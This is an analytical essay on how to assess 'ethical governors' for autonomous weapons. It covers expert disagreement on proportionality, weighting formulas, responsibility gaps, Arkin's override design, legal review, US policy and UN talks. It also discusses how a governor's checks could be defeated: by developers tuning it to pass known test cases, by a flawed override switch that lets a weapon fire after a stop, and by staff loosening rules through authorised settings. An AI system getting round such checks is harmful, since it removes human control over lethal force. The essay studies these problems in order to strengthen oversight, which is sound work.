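None of the four fields was military. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to try again to change a patient's mind, and the Andersons thought machines were less likely to be used for that decision because it is so sensitive. A governor can't avoid sensitive decisions, because it has to judge whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths it may cause.

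### How far experts agree on proportionality

The best evidence on that question is an experiment that De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) published as *Unreliable Protection*. Three of the five researchers had described it in detail in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019). The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public.

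Each participant read about two planned attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The researchers specified that a less harmful attack would not achieve the same advantage, so participants had to judge only proportionality. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could allow the attack only if it killed no civilians, allow it with almost any number of civilian deaths, name the highest acceptable number of deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer. Some participants first considered an attack that would kill 30 civilians, which let the researchers check whether that number influenced later answers.

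The table gives the answers of participants who named a number. The range in brackets covers the middle half of their answers.

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half) | Air base: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

The academics and officers understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they disagreed on how many deaths to accept. Even within the middle half of the academics' answers, the limits for the headquarters differed by a factor of ten.

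Suppose an attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians. At least half of the academics who named a number would permit it, and at least half of the officers who named one would refuse it. Whether a governor permitted or refused the attack, its verdict would match the majority of one expert panel.

Nationality affected the answers too. Among both academics and officers, Americans gave higher limits than the others and differed more among themselves. Participants' academic discipline and combat experience made no substantial difference. Statman and colleagues suggested calling a group's judgements reliable if the range of the middle half of its answers was no greater than the median. When they divided the academics and officers into Americans and others, every group exceeded this threshold for both targets. The ratio of that range to the median ran from 1.15, for non-American academics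 judging the headquarters, to 5.43, for American officers judging the same target.

Better case descriptions might reduce the spread in experts' answers. In a response printed with the Hebrew report, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer attributed part of the disagreement to different estimates of the military advantage. An assessor could check this by telling half the panel how long the attack would delay the enemy's next offensive. If that half's answers are closer together than the other half's, the original description was too vague.

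In another response, the legal scholar Amichai Cohen challenged the search for a number. He argued that proportionality protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm and give warnings before an attack, and to investigate deaths afterwards. A panel could judge whether a governor allows for these steps, and its members might agree on this more than they do on numbers. The experiment did not test this, and its designers called for research on whether armies keep harm to the necessary minimum.

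Experts agree when the expected harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage, so an assessor can treat such cases as pass or fail. For cases in between, it is more informative to report where the governor's limit falls among the experts' answers. If the governor allowed up to 40 deaths for the headquarters, it would be stricter than at least three-quarters of the academics who named a number and at least half of the officers. An assessor could compare the Georgia Tech prototype's limits with the experts' answers in this way only after somebody defined "low", "medium" and "high" harm as numbers.

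An assessor can also test the governor's sensitivity to facts without an agreed limit, by writing pairs of cases that differ only in the number of civilians or the value of the target. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* reports an earlier experiment in which 331 legal experts judged targeted killings and responded to the facts that ought to matter. If experts become stricter as expected deaths rise, the governor should not become more permissive.

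Nallur wrote that no known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate. The experiment suggests that experts lack a reliable method too, but this is a weak defence of governors. When officers disagree, an attack may get a second opinion, whereas a fleet of weapons running the same software would apply the same disputed limit everywhere.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the experiment, concludes that the experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which gives a governor's developers little to encode.

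### An opinion survey is not a panel

Arkin's project also ran an online survey of the military, policymakers, robotics researchers and the public, which closed in October 2007. The survey asked about general attitudes, so it cannot replace a panel's verdicts on specific cases. For example, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, but that does not settle whether a drone may bomb a convoy beside an occupied taxi.

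Most respondents would not qualify for a panel. Military respondents and policymakers, who came closest to qualifying, were less demanding. They were more likely than roboticists and the public to favour the same standards for robots and soldiers. Citing the 66% as expert opinion would therefore misrepresent the respondents with the most relevant experience.

The survey is more relevant to how a panel's results should be used. Someone who thinks robots should meet higher standards has reason to prefer the cautious governor to the permissive one, even though the cautious one has a lower kappa. But 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in either open warfare or covert operations, and a governor that matched the lawyers in every case would not answer that objection.

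### Weights from simulation data

In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose taking experts out of part of the process. They consider weapons tested in too many simulated situations for people to judge each one. They assume that designers can already score ethical attributes, such as proportionality, and propose calculating each score's weight in the total from how the scores vary across the simulations.

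One example compares two scenarios in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon. The average score for force protection is 15 in scenario 1 and 8 in scenario 2. The average score for proportionality is 4 in scenario 1 and 10 in scenario 2. A higher weighted total makes a scenario more suitable for the weapon. The data are 1,200 synthetic values, not results from a weapon or a full simulation.

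| Basis for the weights | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance between the data and an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison of each attribute's entropy with the others' | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

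Using the expert's expectations reverses the ranking. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement should be part of the calculation. The reversal also shows that the ranking can depend on the choice of formula, and the formulas have faults.

The entropy method contradicts its rationale. Akay and colleagues argue that an attribute deserves less weight if its variance is similar in every scenario, because it does little to distinguish them. But entropy is highest when the variances are equal, so the formula gives such an attribute more weight. In the example, the two scenarios account for 74% and 26% of the variance in force protection, and for 20% and 80% of the variance in proportionality. Proportionality therefore receives the lower weight, even though its variance differs more between the scenarios.

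The method that uses an expert gives an attribute more weight the further the data depart from what the expert expected. If the expert had correctly predicted the 20% and 80% for proportionality, the distance would be zero and proportionality would have no weight. When there are only two attributes, the remaining formula gives them equal weights whatever the data contain.

Even a corrected formula would measure variation, which is different from moral importance. Akay and colleagues write that casualties should have less weight if they stay high in all scenarios. That makes sense for choosing between scenarios with equal casualties, but a governor also has to decide whether to attack at all, and high casualties in every scenario are a reason to refuse them all. Under the proposal, though, the decision maker has already expressed each attribute's importance in its scoring scale. Expert judgement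 then enters when somebody sets the scale, and an assessor still has to compare the system's final verdicts with an expert panel's.

### Unstable intuitions and shared bias

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to basing machine ethics on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's judgements, and they argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. They add that intuition doesn't help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would not let a machine decide such cases, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice.

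Their evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave as their beliefs require, not whether their intuitions are sound. The Andersons maintain that long and careful thought about ethics produces expertise. The proportionality experiment gives each side some support. Academics' answers shifted with the order of the two attacks and with the irrelevant figure of 30 deaths, while the researchers found no such effects among the officers. Both groups still responded to the value of the target, which the public did not do reliably.

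Hooker and Kim would derive rules from reason instead. On their account, an action is wrong if the agent's reasons for it would no longer hold once everyone with those reasons acted the same way. This test works well for fake surrenders. If all soldiers faked surrender whenever it helped them, nobody would trust a white flag and the trick would stop working. It is hard to see how the test could set a limit on civilian deaths. Developers could derive some of a governor's prohibitions this way, but they would still need another source for proportionality.

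Hooker and Kim also criticise the Andersons' use of scores. If a company could benefit 10,000 people by sending an innocent manager to prison, the wrong done to her would need a score of −10,001 to block the action, but only −2 if one person benefited. Arkin's prototype avoids this problem because no total can outweigh its prohibitions.

Experts whose judgements are stable may still share a bias. Lawyers who took the same course in the same army may agree because of what the course left out. Statman and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for reliable judgement, since experts can agree on a mistake. Drawing experts from several countries would expose some shared assumptions but would probably lower the agreement rate.

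Kremnitzer's response suggests a more direct check, which is to ask decision makers what loss among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. An assessor can do this by giving half the panel the original case and the other half the same case with the sides reversed. If the panel accepts 50 deaths among enemy civilians but only five among its own, a governor that matches its verdicts will reproduce the bias.

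### Right verdicts and right reasons

Purves and colleagues object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. To support this, they imagine a racist who joins a just war to kill people of an ethnic group he hates. He attacks only lawful targets and obeys every rule, yet most people would find it disturbing to send him. They argue that a weapon that kills without any moral reasons is objectionable in a similar way.

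A defender of the governor can reply that the racist is disturbing partly because his hatred might lead him to break the rules later, whereas a machine has no hatred. But in the example he never breaks them, and the unease may remain. Someone who shares it has a reason to prefer a human soldier whose verdicts are equally good. Agreement rates cannot settle whether that reason would still prevail if the machine killed far fewer civilians.

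Reasons also matter to an assessor for a more practical purpose, because a governor that reaches the right verdict on the wrong basis may be wrong when the facts change. In the cemetery mission, for example, if a panel spared the soldiers because they were mourning, the prototype's verdict would match only by luck. An assessor can compare the constraint the governor reports with the reason each expert gave, and count how often both the verdict and the reason match. This would not satisfy Purves and colleagues, because reporting a reason is different from acting on it.

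### New cases

A governor that agrees with experts on test cases may not agree with them on the battlefield. Developers who see the cases can adjust the governor until it passes, and even developers who don't see them may imagine the same kinds of scene as the test writers. The assessor should therefore have someone outside the project write new cases after the developers have finished, and use each set only once. Once the developers know which cases the governor got wrong, a better score on the same set shows mainly that they fixed those cases.

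Fresh cases should also differ in kind from those the governor's developers used. If they worked with convoys in open country, a hundred more such convoys would test little. The assessor can hold back a whole type of scene, such as river ports, and compare the governor's agreement with the experts on ports with its agreement on convoys. If kappa is 0.8 for convoys and 0.3 for ports, and the experts agree with one another equally well on both, the governor's rules depend on something peculiar to convoys. The weapon should not operate in ports until the developers find out what it is.

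A court judgement or a new national manual can change how the experts read a rule, so the assessor should date the panel's answers and repeat a sample of cases after any such change. If the lawyers' verdicts have changed and the governor's have not, its old agreement score is out of date.

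## Responsibility, control of the rules and legal review

A governor could pass all four tests and still permit the killing of a civilian. The tests do not determine who should be held responsible for that death. They also evaluate the governor under a given set of rules, although the force that uses the weapon writes those rules and can change them.

### Sparrow's argument

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly bear the blame when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He started from the premise that a force fights justly only if someone can answer for each wrongful death, then ruled out the candidates:

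- **The programmer** may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and could not have predicted the attack.
- **The commander** ordered the mission, but the order did not determine what the weapon attacked.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so punishing it would achieve nothing.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical, although, as Arkin and colleagues note, he accepted that robots might one day distinguish war crimes from lawful force. His objection would therefore stand even if an ethical governor agreed perfectly with experts.

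Arkin's group replied that forces already use mines, cruise missiles and automatic ship's guns, which apply force with some autonomy. Apart from anti-personnel mines, people do not generally consider these weapons unethical. But this reply works only for weapons whose behaviour users can predict. A sailor who switches on a ship's gun knows it will fire at fast objects coming towards the ship, but a commander cannot know in the same way whether a drone will mistake a shepherd's stick for a rifle.

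Written rules make a governor more predictable because people can inspect them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, since their operators can no longer predict what they will do. Arkin's group kept opaque learning out of the ethical components and allowed only changes to them that people can read. However, a modern weapon's classifier is often a neural network, and the governor accepts its labels. The gap can therefore reappear in the classifier even if people can inspect every rule.

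### The responsibility advisor

Arkin's main answer to Sparrow was the responsibility advisor, which prompts people to accept specific responsibilities before the weapon is deployed. It takes the operator through five steps.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server checks these details.
2. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved.
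3. The advisor displays each obligation to use lethal force in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator has to accept the obligations one at a time.
4. It displays any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts each change.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The people who write the rules of engagement are also responsible for their content, and the people who turn them into machine rules are responsible for the translation.

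The group tested the advisor on the cemetery mission and on a mission based on helicopter footage, in which a pilot was told to kill a wounded man. An experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions both times. The tests did not show whether operators would read them, and someone who has to accept a dozen obligations before every flight may soon click through them. To check this, an assessor could insert an obviously wrong obligation, such as an order to engage ambulances, and count how many operators accept it.

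### Overrides

The design also lets people override the governor's verdict. Let G mean that the governor permits the attack, and let O mean that the operator has switched on an override. The weapon may fire if exactly one of G and O is true (G ⊕ O, an "exclusive or").

| Governor permits (G) | Override on (O) | Weapon may fire | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The governor's refusal stands |
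| No | Yes | Yes | People order an attack that the governor blocked |
| Yes | No | Yes | The governor's permission stands |
| Yes | Yes | No | The operator stops an attack that the governor permitted |

Using the same switch to stop attacks the governor permits and to allow attacks it forbids is dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a convoy and the operator stops it, so G and O are both true. A minute later a school bus arrives and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, G is false and O is true, so the weapon may fire even though the operator turned on the override to stop the attack. An assessor should test this sequence to see whether the software clears the override when the governor's verdict changes.

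Two separate signals would remove the problem. A is true when authorised people have ordered the attack despite a refusal, and S is true when someone has pressed stop. The weapon may fire only if (G ∨ A) ∧ ¬S is true, so the stop always takes priority.

Arkin's group made it much harder to order an attack than to stop one. One operator can stop an attack immediately. Overriding a refusal takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and the operator must first read and acknowledge each prohibition the attack would violate. The system then reports the override to higher authorities. The group also suggested notifying international authorities, though few armed forces would be likely to agree. It thought it might be wise not to allow refusals to be overridden at all, so that the system could err only by holding fire.

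When people override a governor's refusal, responsibility is fairly easy to assign because they chose to attack after a written warning. Sparrow's argument is about the harder case, in which nobody overrides the governor and it permits a killing nobody intended.

### Whether a record meets the argument

A record of approvals can show who made each choice, but whether it is fair to blame that person depends on what they knew and what they could control.

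| Why a civilian died | Who may have to answer | What the record needs to contain |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer left a condition out of a rule | The programmer and whoever approved the rule | The legal text, the formula and the approval |
| The classifier made more mistakes than its test report stated | The developer or the testers | How and where they measured the error rate |
| The classifier made mistakes at the reported rate | The commander who accepted that rate | The figure the commander saw before the mission |
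| Two people overrode a prohibition | Both of them | The warning and their acceptance |
| The enemy used a trick that nobody could reasonably have expected | Possibly nobody | The sensor data and the results of earlier tests |

Suppose testers report that a drone's classifier mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a combatant, and a commander sends the drone over 2,000 civilians. The commander should expect about two mistakes and can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk. But if the true rate is one in 20, the drone will make about 100 mistakes. The commander's signature does not make it fair to blame them for the testers' error.

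The record therefore meets Sparrow's objection in many cases, but not in the one in the last row of the table. A defender of the governor can point out that a soldier's honest mistake may also leave nobody to blame. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so several careful people could contribute to a wrongful death without any of them committing a crime. The state would still be responsible, because Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. State responsibility would probably not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to answer for the death.

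A record can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. They will easily find the operator who signed by typing a name, although that operator may have had less control than anyone else. For each signature, an assessor should ask what the signer could have changed.

### Who controls the rules

In 2011 Matthias raised a different problem, which is whether a governor can restrain a force that writes and adjusts the governor's rules. A steam engine cannot reset its own governor, but an army can. Under Arkin's design, staff could loosen the limits in several authorised ways:

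- switch off a prohibition
- lower the certainty threshold
- redraw a kill zone
- raise a target's military necessity to level 5, which removes the limit on civilian harm.

After any of these changes, the governor may permit an attack that it blocked the day before, and its log will record the decision as properly authorised. Changing a long-term rule takes two people, but both may report to the same commander.

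A governor can thus restrain a weapon, an operator or a junior officer, but not the authority that sets its rules. Defenders can reply that armies also write the rules for their soldiers and run many of the courts that try them, and that these rules and courts still prevent crimes. Rules adopted in calm conditions can make an angry decision harder to carry out later. But soldiers provide a check that software does not. A commander who gives 500 soldiers an unlawful order needs many of them to cooperate, and some may refuse or report it, whereas one update can change the rules in 500 drones.

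Giving one of the keys to someone outside the chain of command, such as a civilian judge, would answer Matthias's objection more directly. The manufacturer could also hold a key, but that would conflict with current US policy. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires contract clauses that prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying AI systems on which national security agencies rely. An army has reason to want such clauses, since a supplier with a veto could disable its weapons during a war.

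A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. The AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports.

An assessor can test who controls the rules by asking a few officers to make the governor permit an attack that the panel of lawyers refused. The officers should have only their normal access and use only authorised settings. The assessor should report how long it took, how many people had to approve, and whether anyone outside the chain of command found out.

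### The dignity objection

Some critics object to how a governed weapon decides to kill, and would oppose it even if it never made a mistake and somebody always answered for its actions. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The argument is that killing a person is so serious that a human being should consider the decision. On this view, a machine that compares sensor data with a threshold does not understand what a life is worth, so its victim dies without anyone having recognised them as a person.

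The usual reply is that people using other weapons also kill without considering the individual. Gunners who shell a trench may never see who is in it, and a soldier may kill out of panic or hatred. It is hard to see why these killings respect the victims' dignity more than killing by a governed drone does.

Critics can answer that the gunners at least decide to attack that trench at that moment. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The strength of this answer depends on the mission. A commander who limits the drone to one trench for ten minutes knows almost as much about the attack as the gunners do.

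The main question is whether saving lives can outweigh the loss of dignity. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and governed drones would kill four. A defender of the drones would argue that the six survivors also have dignity, and that civilians in the area would choose the drones. Someone who treats the ban on machine killing as absolute would still reject the drones, just as many people reject torture even when it might save lives.

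No test of the governor can settle this objection, but an assessor can report relevant facts, such as whether the weapon targets people or only objects, and whether a person considers each attack. The objection is weak for a weapon that only shoots down missiles.

### Transparency, verifiability and taking the initiative

Researchers in machine ethics have proposed further requirements for a robot's reasoning. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe a controller with a separate ethical layer that meets three of them. They tried it on real robots, using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as sample rules.

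*Transparency* means that people can inspect how the robot reached its decision. The controller includes an "ethical black box", which records the work of the ethical layer, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Bremner and colleagues argue that recording sensor data is not enough, because people also need to follow the reasoning from the data to the action. They therefore wrote the decision rules in terms of the robot's beliefs, goals and plans.

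Besides the true-or-false statements on the prototype's blackboard, investigators would need a governor's log to record the certainty of each identification, the release positions that the estimator rejected, the version of the rules and any overrides. The aircraft should transmit the log regularly because a crash could destroy the only copy.

Bremner and colleagues want such records open to outside scrutiny, even if this exposes companies to liability. An enemy could learn from a weapon's log how to deceive the weapon, so armed forces would have a stronger reason for secrecy than most companies do. Armed forces could let security-cleared investigators from outside the chain of command read the log, but the public would have to trust those investigators.

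*Verifiability* means that someone can prove that the reasoning follows a given code. The earlier proof by Dennis and colleagues covered a rebuilt version of the consequence engine. In the newer work, a tool translates the robot's own decision program into a form the model checker can examine, which reduces the risk that the verified program differs from the one the robot runs. The proof still does not cover the sensors or the simulator that predicts what people will do. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they can prove that it acts for the right reasons, meaning that its choice follows from its rules and beliefs.

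Their other requirement is that a robot be *proactive*, meaning it acts when doing nothing would allow harm. A governor that only checks proposed attacks cannot do this. Designers could let it propose warnings or calls for medical help. Letting it start attacks would be much riskier, because the component that checks the use of force would then also propose it.

### What Article 36 asks

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article sets no procedure or standard of evidence and does not require states to publish their findings. The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, reviews weapons under its own policy.

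Reviewers normally examine the weapon's expected use and do not have to foresee every possible misuse. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering, and when its use would be lawful. They might approve a governor for attacks on warships in the open sea but reject it for use in a town.

The legal review has to include the governor's rules because they help to determine what the weapon attacks. These rules can change after the review, and lawyers cannot repeat the whole process whenever a commander issues orders. They therefore need to define what staff may change without a new review. For example, they might approve certain types of target, certain kinds of terrain and a minimum for the certainty threshold. The review does not make every attack within those limits lawful, so the commander still has to apply the law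 to the circumstances of each one.

### How Athena AI's developer prepared for review

Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe how an Australian company prepared a system called Athena AI. The system looks for people and objects that an attacker may not target, including non-combatants, protected symbols, and people who show signs of surrender or injury. It is not an ethical governor, because it alerts an operator and does not block the weapon. But its developers also had to turn the laws of war into software rules, and they kept several kinds of evidence:

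- **Scenarios.** A former military legal officer wrote difficult cases based on limited intelligence. Academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them, and the team used them to work out the software's rules.
- **A legal and ethical framework.** In workshops, lawyers, philosophers and specialists in human performance helped to produce a 70-page document. The team reviews it every six months, taking account of changes in the law, the classifier's performance and advice from weapons review experts.
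- **A risk matrix.** For each ethical risk, it records what the team will do, who is responsible and when they will do it.
- **A history of each neural network.** The team can trace the data and settings used to train it, its results on footage it had not seen, and the standard it had to meet.

The scenarios are relevant to completeness, and the results on unseen footage are relevant to practicality. The workshops are not a test of agreement with experts, because the experts helped design the system. The article does not describe any search for conflicts between rules.

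The article gives no error rates and reports no outcome from a legal review. One of its authors works for Athena AI, and several others work for the research centre that helped develop it. The article therefore shows how a developer can organise evidence, but not whether the evidence would satisfy a reviewer.

Roberson and colleagues point out that legal reviews usually happen late in the purchasing process, which leaves little opportunity to revise the design. Involving reviewers earlier solves that problem but may compromise their independence, so a lawyer who helped write the framework should not also decide whether the weapon passes review.

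### The US directive

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Congressional Research Service, quoted by AP). A person does not have to approve every attack. In some circumstances, choosing the area, time and type of target may be enough.

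The 2023 version also requires realistic testing, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve a weapon that selects its own targets, once before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers review it at both stages.

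It is unclear whether this version was still in force in late 2026. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, until 3 September to issue an update and required a yearly review. An assessor should confirm which version applies before using it as a standard.

Other US documents point towards greater autonomy. Military targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine also anticipates that future warfare may be so fast that it requires completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and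 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

How well the department follows its policies depends partly on its staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the department's six tenets for responsible AI. These tenets come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than a directive. The GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, some at an early stage. Four said their project requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April,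 according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to represent the department, but an assessor should not assume that someone else is monitoring the weapon.

Reviews may also have to be quick. A US memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, generally allows ten days for a legal review, starting when the reviewers have the necessary information. An expert panel that judges some cases twice, a few weeks apart, would have to finish before the ten days begin.

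### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that in 2021 they sent the subject back to a group of experts and reaffirmed principles from 2019, under which humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times. A state that accepts these principles cannot blame the ethical governor for a wrongful killing, but it still has to decide which people are responsible.

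Before the parties held another review conference in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules relatively soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the parties chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

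Legal reviewers have to apply existing law, which could change if states adopt the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. A governed drone that attacks soldiers would then be illegal however well it performed in tests, while one that attacks only radars might remain lawful. Developers should therefore keep test results for attacks on people separate from those for attacks on objects.

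### Which requirements the four tests help to meet

| Requirement | What the tests contribute | What somebody still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review under Article 36 | All four provide evidence, and lawyers' verdicts on cases are the most direct | Whether a treaty bans the weapon, and which error rates are acceptable |
| Realistic testing under the 2023 US directive | Practicality covers timing, sensors, jamming and deception | Whether the officials approve the weapon |
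| Human judgement under the 2023 US directive | Practicality shows whether an operator has time to intervene | Which level of judgement is "appropriate" |
| Verifiability | Consistency tests can use formal proof | Whether the proven rules match the law |
| Transparency | Agreement tests compare the governor's stated reasons with the experts' | What the log contains and who may read it |
| Responsibility | Practicality supplies the error rates that a commander needs to know | Who answers for each kind of failure |
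| Control of the rules | Repeating the agreement test can reveal that someone has loosened a rule | Who may change the rules, and who outside the force finds out |
| Dignity | Nothing | Whether a machine may decide to kill a person |

Assessors should address questions about dignity and legal bans before testing a governor. If a government has decided that no machine may choose to kill a person, assessors do not need to spend months testing a governor for a weapon that would do so.
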